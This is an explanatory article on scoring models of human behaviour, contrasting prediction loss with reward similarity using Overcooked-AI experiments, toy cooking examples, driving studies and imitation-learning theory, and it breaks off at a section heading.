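# Evaluating models of human behaviour by prediction loss and by similarity of reward

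## What is a model of human behaviour, and how is one scored?

A human model is a program that predicts or imitates what people do in a task. Psychologists use such models to forecast choices in experiments. Engineers use them as practice partners for robots and software assistants, because practice with real people is slow and expensive. Much of the research on scoring these models uses small games, where the computer logs every move and the rules define what counts as doing well.

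The cooking game Overcooked-AI is a common choice. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, wait, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. A game typically lasts 400 steps. Different kitchen layouts are hard for different reasons. In Cramped Room the cooks keep colliding, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a dish alone.

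A *situation* ("state" in most papers) is everything that matters about the kitchen at one time step, such as where the cooks stand, what they hold and how full each pot is. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a *human model* is a policy meant to predict or imitate people. An *episode* is one complete game. *Demonstrations* are recorded sequences of situations and the actions people took in them. In a *rollout*, the model acts by itself, and its actions determine which situations come next. *Reward* is the total task score of one run. Two cooks who deliver seven soups at 20 points each earn a reward of 140.

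Strictly, a policy of this kind depends only on the present situation. But people have habits and half-finished plans, so some human models also use the preceding history. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found in *AssistanceZero* that including this history improved their predictions of what people did when building houses in a version of Minecraft.

### What the models are for

Some researchers want the predictions themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, adapted a large language model to more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They suggested that psychologists could use the resulting model, Centaur, to try out an experimental design before recruiting participants. Other models stand in for people in tests of AI partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), for instance,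 supplies four such models that play the cooperative card game Hanabi.

The third use of a human model is as a partner for an assistant in training. The training aims to find a *best response*, the assistant policy that gets the most reward when paired with a given human model. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained kitchen assistants for 500 rounds of 200,000 steps each, or a quarter of a million games, which is too many to play with human volunteers. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that a model's resemblance to people and its usefulness as a training partner are separate qualities, and that most evaluations check only the resemblance.

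### How people build them

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. In the kitchen this is a six-way classification problem. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per floor plan, or 18,000 time steps. Cloning assumes nothing about what people are trying to do, but the model has to learn everything from the recordings, including how to make soup.

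Noisily optimal models start from the other end. They assume that people pursue the reward and make random errors along the way. In the standard version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with what it earns:

P(course of action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The number β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose one route earns 10 and another earns 8. With β = 0, the model gives each route a probability of 50%. With β = 1, it gives the better route 88%, and as β grows further, the model approaches a perfect optimiser. The model needs very little data, but it predicts poorly when people repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a slightly longer route four days running. On the fifth day, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route, because it treats each deviation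 as an independent random error. The paper instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, so that a person's early actions reveal which policy they follow.

A *self-play agent* learns by reinforcement learning with copies of itself. It ends up close to optimal, and researchers sometimes use it as a human model when they have no human data. Yang and colleagues reasoned that people are usually nearer to optimal than to random, so they started behaviour cloning from a self-play agent's weights instead of random weights. They call this an *optimal behaviour prior*.

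Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, mixed imitation with search. Pure imitation of strong players, they observed, gives programs that predict those players well and play noticeably worse than they do. Their method, piKL, first clones a policy τ from human games, which they call the anchor. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

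expected reward of π − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/τ) over the actions π takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π wanders off. With a very large λ the result is the cloned policy again, and with λ = 0 only reward matters. For a single decision the solution has a simple form:

π(action) ∝ τ(action) × exp(reward of action / λ)

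Suppose a cloned cook waits with probability 0.6 and fetches an onion with probability 0.4, and search finds that fetching is worth one point more than waiting. piKL raises the probability of fetching to 0.42 at λ = 10, to 0.64 at λ = 1, and to almost 1 at λ = 0.1. If the anchor gave every action the same probability, the formula would become the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. So piKL is in effect a noisily optimal model whose default behaviour comes from recordings of people.

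The reward estimates come from looking ahead. In chess and Go, the program plays out continuations from the current position, mostly exploring moves to which the cloned policy assigns high probability or that have turned out well so far. For chess players rated around 1900, this search raised the share of moves where the program's first choice matched the human's from 53.2% to 54.3%. In the board game Diplomacy, setting λ = 0.1 left that share about the same and multiplied the score by 1.4. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of λ values to represent weaker and stronger Hanabi players.

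### Prediction loss

The usual score asks how much probability the model gave to what the person actually did. *Prediction loss* is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here T is the number of recorded actions, sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action the human took. A lower value means better predictions. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

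If the model gave probability 0.5 to the action a person took, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and the average over two such actions is 1.50. Because the loss is logarithmic, confidence in a wrong prediction raises it much more than confidence in a correct one lowers it. Changing the probability given to the person's action from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the loss by 0.68, while changing it from 0.5 to 0.01 increases the loss by 3.91. The loss is infinite if the person takes an action to which the model gave probability zero.

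Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the choices people made. Centaur's loss of 0.44 on people who were not in its training data corresponds to a probability of 64% per choice. The same language model without Centaur's extra training had a loss of 0.58, which corresponds to 56%.

Losses from different tasks are not comparable. In the kitchen task, guessing uniformly at random among six actions gives a loss of 1.79, so a model with a loss of 1.89 would predict worse than random guessing. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where a player has over 20,000 conceivable actions, 1.89 was the lowest loss that any of their eight human models achieved for people building alone.

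A large neural network can reach a very low loss on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep some demonstrations, called *held-out data*, out of training and use them only for scoring. The choice of held-out data determines what the score measures. Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment, which tests how well a model predicts new people. Researchers who study the kitchen game more often hold out whole games, but they have few recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the recordings from 2019, split 70/30, which leaves nine games for training and three for testing on the Forced Coordination layout.

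Even a perfect model has a loss above zero if people act unpredictably. For example, a cook might turn left at a certain spot 80% of the time and wait 20% of the time, with nothing in the situation to indicate which. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50, and no model can do better in the long run. A model that predicts 50/50 scores 0.69. One that predicts 95/5 scores 0.64, even though it correctly treats turning left as more likely. The average loss is always the person's unpredictability (the entropy, 0.50 here) plus a penalty for the model's error. This penalty is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time of the model from the person.

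With real people, we can't observe the two parts separately. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) makes this point about economic models, and proposes estimating the best achievable score with a lookup table of how people responded to each combination of features. That works when the same combinations recur often, but exact situations seldom recur in a kitchen. Training a more flexible model gives only an upper limit on the lowest achievable loss. In *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), neural networks predicted people's exploratory choices better than simpler models had, yet those choices remained harder to predict than others. The paper notes that the remaining gap does not prove true randomness, since an unmeasured influence would produce the same gap.

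One way around the difficulty is to replace the person in an experiment with a *simulated human*, a hand-built policy, so that the right answer is known. Yang and colleagues did this, and could mark on their charts the simulated human's own loss on the games it played.

### Reward similarity

The other common score ignores individual actions. Let the model play, add up what it earns, and compare the total with what people earn in the same task:

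difference = | average reward of the model's rollouts − average reward of people |

*Reward similarity* is higher when the difference between the model's reward and people's is smaller. In a two-player game, the model's reward also depends on its partner, which is usually a second copy of the model. Carroll and colleagues reported that most of their behaviour-cloned models of people playing a cooking game, paired this way, did about as well as an average human on three kitchen layouts and significantly worse on the other two. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a task that involves choosing repeatedly between two options that pay out points. Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, a difference within the three-point margin the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent.

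This comparison of points earned is easy to confuse with a comparison of *reward functions*, the rules that set how much each outcome is worth. When nobody knows what a person values, researchers can try to infer such a rule from the person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to measure how far apart two inferred rules are. They wanted such a measure because different rules can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that ranks three outcomes A, B, C and one that ranks them A, C, B will both choose A, and they will behave differently only when A is unavailable. In the kitchen, the rule is already known to be 20 points per soup, so the only question is how many soups the model delivers.

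Prediction loss and reward similarity also test a model in different situations. To compute the loss, a program steps through a recorded human game and has the model predict each next choice. The next situation is always the one the human reached, whatever the model predicted. In a rollout, the next situation follows from the model's own choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game of two options, one paying off 80% of the time and the other 20%, which swap without warning after 50 trials. A model that repeats the previous choice with some fixed probability predicts an adaptive player quite well. It misses the player's switch, but one trial later the new choice is in the record and the model copies it. In a rollout, the previous choice is the model's own, so it tends to stay with the option that now pays off less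 often.

Yang and colleagues compared simulated cooks trained by behaviour cloning with and without an optimal behaviour prior. Both kinds had almost the same prediction loss, but the cooks without the prior never delivered a soup. The researchers concluded that it is not obvious how to judge the quality of a human model, since models with equal loss can behave in radically different ways. They thought similarity of reward might be the better measure, though "not bulletproof", because a model that had memorised its training data would earn exactly the reward in the demonstrations.

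## How can two models with the same prediction loss behave so differently?

Prediction loss is an average, so good predictions of one kind of action can offset bad predictions of another. For example, a hypothetical cook has six possible actions. At every step, the cook waits with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes the one move that is useful at that moment, such as stepping towards the onions. The other four moves change nothing.

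Suppose there are two models of this cook. Model A gives probability 0.5 to waiting and 0.1 to each of the five moves. It is exactly right about how often the cook waits and contains no information about cooking. Model B gives 0.053 to waiting and 0.947 to the useful move. It is right about what to do next, but it hardly ever pauses. Because the cook waits half the time, each model's loss is the mean of its loss on waits and its loss on useful moves:

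Model A: ½ × (−ln 0.5) + ½ × (−ln 0.1) = ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 2.30 = 1.50

Model B: ½ × (−ln 0.053) + ½ × (−ln 0.947) = ½ × 2.94 + ½ × 0.05 = 1.50

The cook's own policy has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. Both models' losses are higher by the same amount, so we can't distinguish the models by their loss.

The two models behave very differently in a rollout. The cook makes a useful move on 50% of steps, Model A on 10% and Model B on 94.7%. Model A therefore works at a fifth of the cook's speed, and Model B at 1.9 times it. If a soup takes 20 useful moves, then in a 400-step game the cook delivers ten soups, Model A two and Model B almost nineteen.

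Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the loss here can be written more simply:

loss = −½ × ln(probability of waiting × probability of the useful move)

A model has a loss of 1.50 whenever its probabilities for waiting and for the useful move multiply to 0.05, but its speed depends only on the probability of the useful move. A model that gives 0.8 to waiting and 0.0625 to the useful move has the same loss as A and B, and it works at an eighth of the cook's speed. Models with this loss range in speed from about a tenth of the cook's to 1.9 times it. The range shrinks as the loss falls, and only the cook's own policy has a loss of 0.69.

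If anything, the example overstates how well Model A would do, because its wrong moves don't set it back. In a real kitchen, a wrong step takes the cook away from the pot. When Model A moves, it picks the useful move one time in five, so the chance that its next ten moves are all useful is about one in ten million.

### The 2022 experiment

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the cooks that never delivered a soup were much like Model A. At every step, the simulated human they were imitating planned a route to its next task, such as fetching an onion, then either took the first action of the plan or, with probability 0.5, waited. Waiting was its only source of error. The high rate of waiting is based on real games. Overcooked-AI runs on a fast clock, and people do nothing in roughly 40% to 65% of time steps. The researchers fitted two other simulated humans to real players in different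 ways, and preliminary tests gave similar results.

For training data, the researchers drew 40 kitchen layouts at random from about ten trillion possible ones. Each was a seven-by-five grid, with the walls, pots and ingredient dispensers in different places. Two copies of the simulated human played one 400-step game in each kitchen, producing 32,000 recorded actions between them.

The test used five other layouts that were not in the cloning data. The researchers chose them to cover nearly the full range of reward that a self-play agent could earn across the whole collection. In the easiest kitchens, two cooks can work in separate areas and mostly ignore each other, while in the hardest they have to take turns in narrow passages. The simulated human also played these layouts, which provided held-out data for measuring the loss.

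The researchers compared four models with the same neural network design. Plain behaviour cloning started from random weights and learned only from the 40 games. The self-play agent used no human data and learned from 600 million time steps of play with a copy of itself in randomly drawn kitchens. The third model, which used the optimal behaviour prior, started from the self-play agent's weights and then learned from the 40 games. The fourth did the same with every layer frozen except the last, so the demonstrations could change how the network chose actions but not how it represented the kitchen.

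| Model | Loss on training games | Loss on the five test layouts | Reward on the test layouts, paired with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 1.34 | 1.60 | Zero on all five |
| Cloning with the prior | 1.09 | 1.70 | Delivers soups |
| Cloning with the prior, layers frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 | Delivers soups, and does better on the harder layouts |
| Self-play agent | no cloning | Far above the simulated human's own | Far above the simulated human's own |

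Someone choosing by held-out loss would pick plain behaviour cloning, the only one of the four that never completed a delivery.

The plain clones were better than their score of zero suggests. The game gives points only when a soup reaches the counter, and the clones did carry out some of the early steps before getting stuck. But they got stuck in every kitchen, including the easy ones where the cooks barely need each other.

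The self-play agent failed on both measures. It never waits, whereas the simulated human waits on about 55% of steps, so the agent gave very little probability to over half of the recorded actions. It also earned much more reward than the simulated human. It is a more extreme version of Model B, and its result shows that a competent agent can have a very high loss.

### Splitting the loss by action

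Yang and colleagues had expected the prior to help on both measures, so the similar losses surprised them. To find out why the losses were similar, they split the steps in the training data into those where the simulated human waited and those where it did something else, and computed the loss for each group.

On the waiting steps, plain cloning had a lower loss than the simulated human. That can only happen if the model gives waiting more probability than the simulated human does. The two models with the prior had losses on these steps much closer to the simulated human's. Yang and colleagues concluded that without a prior, cloning achieves a low loss in the easiest way, by predicting a lot of waiting.

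The simulated human always gives waiting a probability of at least 0.5, so its loss on its own waits is at most 0.69. If plain cloning did better than that on 55% of the training steps and still averaged 1.34, its average loss on the remaining steps must have been above 2.1, which corresponds to a probability of less than 12% for the action the simulated human took. Picking one of the six actions at random would give 17%.

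How often a cook waits is easy to learn because it is the same in every kitchen. The right move is harder because it depends on where the pots are, what each cook is holding and who is in the way. A network that starts by giving all six actions equal probability has a loss of 1.79. If the cook waits 55% of the time, the network can reduce its loss to 1.41 without using any information about the kitchen, by always giving waiting a probability of 55% and each of the other actions 9%. Any further improvement requires learning something about cooking, and 40 games is very little data for that.

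By this standard, none of the three cloned models predicted well. Plain cloning reached a loss of 1.34 on its training games, only slightly better than the fixed rule, and all three models did worse than the rule on new layouts. Yet the rule, which does not depend on what is happening in the kitchen, would have delivered almost no soups. The models with the prior did deliver soups, because they had learned to cook from self-play before training on any demonstrations.

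The search for an easy reduction in loss explains why a network learns to favour waiting, but not why this one predicted it too often. Learning the true frequency of waiting lowers the loss, but going beyond it raises the loss again. If the fixed rule gave waiting 80% instead of 55%, its loss would rise from 1.41 to 1.57. Too much waiting also wouldn't be enough to produce a reward of zero. A cook who waits too often but otherwise makes the right moves is slow, but would still deliver something in 400 steps. The plain clones must also have been choosing the wrong moves, which fits the loss of over 2.1 on the steps where the simulated human did something other than wait. Yang and colleagues offered the link between overpredicted waiting and zero reward as speculation.

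In their discussion, the researchers write of models with "the exact same loss", but the losses they reported were 1.60, 1.61 and 1.70. This matters less than it might seem to, because the model that behaved worst had the lowest loss, so higher loss can't explain its behaviour. In the toy example of the cook, the losses are exactly equal.

The high losses of all three cloned models matter more. Networks that the researchers trained on games from a test layout itself reached a loss of about 1.10 on that layout, so the cloned models were far from the best achievable loss and could be wrong in many different ways.

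The other limitation is that the simulated human waits at random, regardless of the state of the kitchen, which makes waiting about as easy to learn as an action can be. Real people pause because they are waiting for a soup to finish or for a partner to move, or because they need to think. A model of real people might have to learn something about the task even to predict the pauses.

### Real players wait too

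Laidlaw and Dragan ran into the same problem with recordings of real people playing Overcooked-AI, where most actions were also "stay", the game's name for waiting. To find out how much their own human model gained from information about the reward, which players earn by delivering soup, they built a version without that information. They sampled thousands of random policies, recorded how each one played, and trained a network on the recordings to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier ones.

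On real human games, this predictor had about the same loss and accuracy (how often its top guess was correct) as behaviour cloning, mostly because it kept predicting "stay". Laidlaw and Dragan then dropped every step on which the person had stayed, removed "stay" from the possible predictions, and scored the models again. The predictor now did badly, but behaviour cloning did not. The Boltzmann model, which had looked no better than random guessing on the full data, improved. So at least this part of the 2022 result does not depend on a simulated human. Real people stay in place often enough for a model to get a respectable loss without modelling their goals.

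Dropping the waits separates the two toy models. Model A now gives each of the five moves a probability of 0.2, so its loss is 1.61, the same as guessing at random. Model B gives the useful move a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. Model B therefore looks like a perfect model of the cook, although it works almost twice as fast, because the new score doesn't measure pace. Pace matters a great deal in a model that will stand in for a person in a shared kitchen. It seems better to report both losses, as Yang and colleagues did.

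A milder correction is to keep some of the waits. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that handle both images and text, includes a test built from recordings of human Overcooked-AI players, and limits "stay" to 10% of the actions to be predicted. That is reasonable for testing whether a model understands the game, but it would distort the scores of models of human behaviour. If waits made up only 10% of the toy cook's scored actions, Model A's loss would be 2.14 and Model B's 0.34, while a perfect copy of the cook would still score 0.69. Model B would score better than the perfect copy because waits would be much rarer in the scored sample than in the cook's actual behaviour.

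In a larger example, from Minecraft, the error shows in the model's actions as well as its predictions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a network that learned to play by behaviour cloning from videos of human players. People press no key and leave the mouse alone on 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game to finish or have stepped away. Early versions of the cloned model did nothing far more often, frequently on more than 95% of frames.

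Part of the cause may be that idle frames come in runs. During a long break, the best prediction after one idle frame is another, and a model that learns this has a very low loss throughout the break. When the model plays by itself, a short pause of its own can look like the start of such a break, so it may stay idle. Consistent with this, the model crafted more items when the researchers removed idle frames from its training data. Removing only runs of three or more worked slightly better than removing every idle frame.

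Larger datasets have not solved the problem. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with the players' controller inputs visible on screen. A model trained on all of it again predicted "no input" too often, so they kept only the stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which made up 55% of the video.

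Filtering like this makes sense if the goal is a program that plays games well, but the filtered demonstrations underrepresent people's pauses. Even a perfect clone of that data would therefore pause less than people do, a bit like Model B, which makes it a worse model of human behaviour.

Models that predict people well can also behave unlike them outside games with a "do nothing" button. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, the language model trained on choices from psychology experiments, predicts people's choices accurately but behaves systematically differently from people when it generates choices by itself.

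### Rare actions that decide the outcome

In most tasks, people spend the majority of their time on routine actions, such as waiting, and the result depends on a few other actions. But every recorded step has equal weight in the loss.

Picking up a dish is a good example because nobody can serve the soup without one. Suppose a cook picks up a dish on five steps of a 400-step game. Two human models are identical except on those steps, where one gives picking up the dish a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. The second model's loss is 3.91 higher on each of the five steps, but only 0.05 higher averaged over the game, which is half the gap between the losses of 1.60 and 1.70 in the 2022 experiment. In a rollout, the first model needs two attempts on average to pick up a dish, while the second needs 100, a quarter of the game, even if it stays in front of the dishes the whole time.

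Prediction loss adds up a model's errors on individual actions, but the model earns a reward only if it completes every step of the task. In the version of the game that Yang and colleagues used, a single soup takes ten presses of "interact": six to pick up three onions and put them in the pot, and one each to start the cooking, take a dish, fill it and serve. A model that does nine of these very well but can't do the tenth earns no reward.

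Researchers who work on self-driving cars have studied this problem more thoroughly than those who model cooks, because they have a strong reason to want a test that involves no driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 networks to imitate an automated expert driver in a simulated town. It measured how far each network's steering angle was from the expert's on recorded drives, then let the networks drive. Its usual measure was the average squared error, which differs from prediction loss but is also an average over all recorded moments.

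The correlation between this error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, out of a maximum of 1, among the better half of the networks. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. Their steering predictions looked about equally good when plotted over time, and both were often somewhat off. But the network that crashed had made a large error in the middle of a turn. It could drive straight for a while, but then it would turn at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

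Codevilla and colleagues also examined three networks trained on dashboard videos of real drivers to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, go left or go right. On straight stretches, all three were between 90.0% and 90.4% accurate. On turns, the worst was right 32.4% of the time and the best 50.7%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Over all the data, the gap between these two was only five points (78.0% against 83.3%), so averaging hid much of their difference on turns. The researchers did not let these networks drive, so it isn't known how many more crashes the weaker one would have had.

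One remedy is to give more weight to the errors that matter most, but it is hard to work out which those are. Codevilla and colleagues reasoned that a steering error does more damage at high speed, so they multiplied each error by the car's speed. This predicted which networks would drive well no better than the plain absolute error did. A simpler measure, counting how often the steering was off by more than a tenth of the correct angle, worked better. In twelve comparisons between different ways of training a network, the network that drove best had the lowest count ten times and the lowest average squared error six times.

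Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*) tested networks in more towns and on harder manoeuvres than earlier studies, and found an even weaker relationship between a network's error on recorded data and how well it drives. One reason they give is that driving data is almost entirely uneventful. Pedestrians seldom step into the road, and even turns and merges are a small part of the total, so the average error mostly reflects how well a network handles an empty lane.

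To identify difficult moments, they ran the network several times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and gave more weight to moments where its outputs varied. This improved the correlation with driving performance by more than 13% over earlier measures. But the method relies on the outputs varying when the network is about to go wrong. If a network is consistently wrong, its outputs hardly vary, so the error gets very little weight.

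## When does a low prediction loss guarantee human-level results?

A model with a low enough prediction loss is certain to earn about as much reward as the person it imitates. How low the loss must be depends on the length of the task and on what the model does after a mistake.

### Compounding error

Prediction loss is measured only in situations that a person reached, and a rollout stays within them only while the model does what the person would have done. If the model makes a mistake, it may walk into a corner where no recorded cook stood. It has no examples of how to get out, so its next action is also more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from the recorded situations.

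This is called *compounding error*. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, trace the observation to Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a car in the 1980s. He noted that it needed examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

In a long task, even a rare mistake is likely to happen at some point. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of a 400-step game without any errors is 0.99 to the power of 400, or 1.8%. The first mistake comes after about 100 steps on average.

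Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, the limit is

reward gap ≤ R × H × ε

The reward gap is the demonstrator's average reward minus the model's. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one run, and H is the number of steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the model's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches.

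Until its first mistake, the model is in situations that the demonstrator also reaches, so the error rate from the recordings applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most H × ε. If the model makes no mistakes, it gets the same reward as the demonstrator; otherwise it gets at most R less.

Papers often assume that each step is worth up to one point. R then equals H, and the limit becomes ε × H². Since no model can lose more than the whole reward, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as H or ε × H², whichever is smaller. In a 400-step game, the limit is informative only if the error rate is below 0.25%. An error rate of 0.01% limits the gap to 4% of R.

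Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the gap is this large. It has only three situations, and every game starts in the first. The right action there leads to the second, where the demonstrator stays for the rest of the game. The wrong action leads to the third, which the demonstrator never reaches. In each situation, the right action earns a point and the wrong one earns nothing.

Brantley and colleagues describe a model that sometimes gets the first action wrong, is always right in the second situation and is always wrong in the third. Suppose it gets the first action wrong 40% of the time in a 400-step game. A recording of the demonstrator contains one step in the first situation and 399 in the second, so the model's error rate on the recording is 0.4/400, or 0.1%. Its prediction loss is 0.51 on the first step and zero on the others, which averages to 0.0013. Yet 40% of its runs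 earn nothing, so it scores on average 160 points out of 400 below the demonstrator. This gap equals the error rate times the square of the number of steps (ε × H²). A model that made mistakes at the same rate but recovered immediately would lose 0.4 points per game.

The limit is much tighter, at u × H × ε, if the error rate is measured in situations that the model itself reaches. Here u is the largest setback that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. In a kitchen, that is often just a step or two. To measure this error rate, researchers have to ask the demonstrator what to do in each situation the model gets into. They can keep asking a trained agent, but they usually can't ask the people in an old set of recordings.

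Brantley and colleagues found a way to avoid asking the demonstrator for more input. They train several clones on different samples of the recordings, then let the model practise the task with a penalty for reaching situations where the clones disagree. In 500 trials of the three-situation game, plain cloning did well on average but sometimes lost a great deal, particularly with few demonstrations. The new method lost little in any trial.

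### The case for prediction loss

Ross and Bagnell's limit uses an error rate, but prediction loss contains more information than that. Adding up the loss over a run gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the entire sequence of actions. If the demonstrator is deterministic (always takes the same action in the same situation) and the model's average loss is L, the model gets through a whole run without departing from the demonstrator's choices with a probability of at least e^(−H × L). It follows that

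reward gap ≤ R × (1 − e^(−H × L))

In the three-situation game, H × L is 0.51, and the formula correctly gives a gap of 40%. So the relevant measure is the total loss over a run, not the average per step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how quickly models improve with more demonstrations. They proved that when cloning minimises prediction loss, the reward gap need not grow with the number of steps. Their proof compares whole games instead of single actions. Imagine a list of every possible game, with the probability P that the demonstrator plays it and the probability Q that the model does. The squared *Hellinger distance* between the two is

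D² = Σ (√P − √Q)²

where the sum runs over all games on the list. It is 0 if the model and the demonstrator play every game equally often, and 2 if they never play the same game. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a model chosen from N candidate policies because it has the lowest loss on n recorded games. If the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

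D² ≤ 2 × ln(N/δ) / n

If the total reward of a game lies between 0 and 1, the model's average reward is at most D below the demonstrator's. The number of steps does not appear in this bound.

For example, with a million candidates, 1,000 recorded games and δ = 5%, D² is at most 0.034 and D at most 0.18. The model's reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 18% of the maximum possible reward, whether a game lasts 40 steps or 4,000. With 40 games, the number that Yang and colleagues used to train their simulated cooks, D could be as high as 0.92, so the shortfall could be as much as 92% of the maximum.

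This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step and work out the worst that could follow. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of games, and the error rate per step that a model can achieve by training on those games may fall as the games get longer. In the three-situation game, for example, the demonstrator makes the crucial first choice once per game, so 1,000 recordings contain 1,000 examples of it, however long the games are. A model trained on them would hardly ever get that choice wrong.

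The result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, which is doubtful for people. It also assumes that the reward is normalised, meaning measured as a share of the maximum. The gap in soups can therefore still double if a game twice as long allows twice as many soups.

The third assumption is that the model shares its parameters across steps, so that it applies the same rule at step 5 as at step 305. A model with a separate rule for each of 400 steps has so many more candidates to choose from that the logarithm of N is 400 times as large, and the dependence on length returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* could prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the demonstrator, because it considers learners that have to work out each situation separately at each step.

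The limit on the gap also depends on whether the demonstrator is deterministic or random. As Cao and Xie (2026) summarise in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a deterministic demonstrator, but only to 1/√n for a random one. Making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many games in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second. Random demonstrators require more data because the learner has to estimate frequencies, whereas a single contrary action rules out a candidate policy if the demonstrator is deterministic. People act randomly and suboptimally, and Foster and colleagues showed that the slower rate is unavoidable for random demonstrators who may also be suboptimal.

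The same mathematics shows how low the loss has to be. Call the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the demonstrator's own unpredictability the excess loss. Over a whole run, the excess adds up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's games and the model's, and D² is never larger than this divergence. Therefore

reward gap ≤ R × √(H × excess loss)

To guarantee a gap of at most 10% of R in a 400-step game, the excess loss must be no more than 0.000025. If the model plays with a copy of itself, the limit is half that, because both cooks' actions count. Yang and colleagues' cloned cooks had losses about 0.5 higher than networks trained on the test layouts themselves, so the theory didn't rule out their zero scores. Researchers can't check the condition for real people, because they don't know exactly how unpredictable people are. These are worst-case limits, though,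 and a model that exceeds them may still do well.

### When the loss is flat and the reward swings

A year before the 2024 result, two of its three authors published an experiment that looks like evidence against prediction loss. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tried to make cloning as easy as possible. Their demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated robot, such as the two-legged Walker2d. The network was deterministic, and so was the simulator apart from the starting position. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each and gave the clones a network design that could represent the demonstrator's policy.

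The clones' held-out loss fell smoothly during training, but their reward in rollouts fluctuated widely between *checkpoints* (saved copies of the network) 5,000 updates apart, and sometimes even between consecutive updates. When the researchers made tiny changes to the weights of a clone that walked well, its loss changed gradually, in almost a straight line, while its reward jumped erratically.

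The swings continued even when every update used fresh demonstrations, so overfitting was not the cause. Larger networks and standard regularisation didn't help either. Block and colleagues traced the problem to the randomness of training on small batches of data. Each update moves the weights slightly at random, which hardly affects any single action, but the robot's own motion amplifies the difference over a thousand steps. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the swings but made training much slower. The best remedy was a running average of the network's recent weights, which required almost no extra computation.

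Foster, Block and Misra also ran a test on Walker2d, in which log loss (prediction loss) tracked reward and squared error tracked it less well. This result can be reconciled with the 2023 experiment, in which the loss measured the distance between the clone's action and the demonstrator's, and the clones were deterministic. Walker2d's actions are continuous, so a deterministic clone whose action is off by a millionth gives the demonstrator's exact action a probability of zero. Its log loss is then infinite, and the Hellinger distance between its runs and the demonstrator's is at its maximum. The 2024 guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the 2023 clones, even though they had plenty of data and a suitable network.

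The experiments also tested different things. A measure can separate good models from bad ones over a wide range and still miss a sudden drop in performance between neighbouring checkpoints. Anyone who picks a single checkpoint by its loss, without running it, risks missing such a drop.

### Continuous actions

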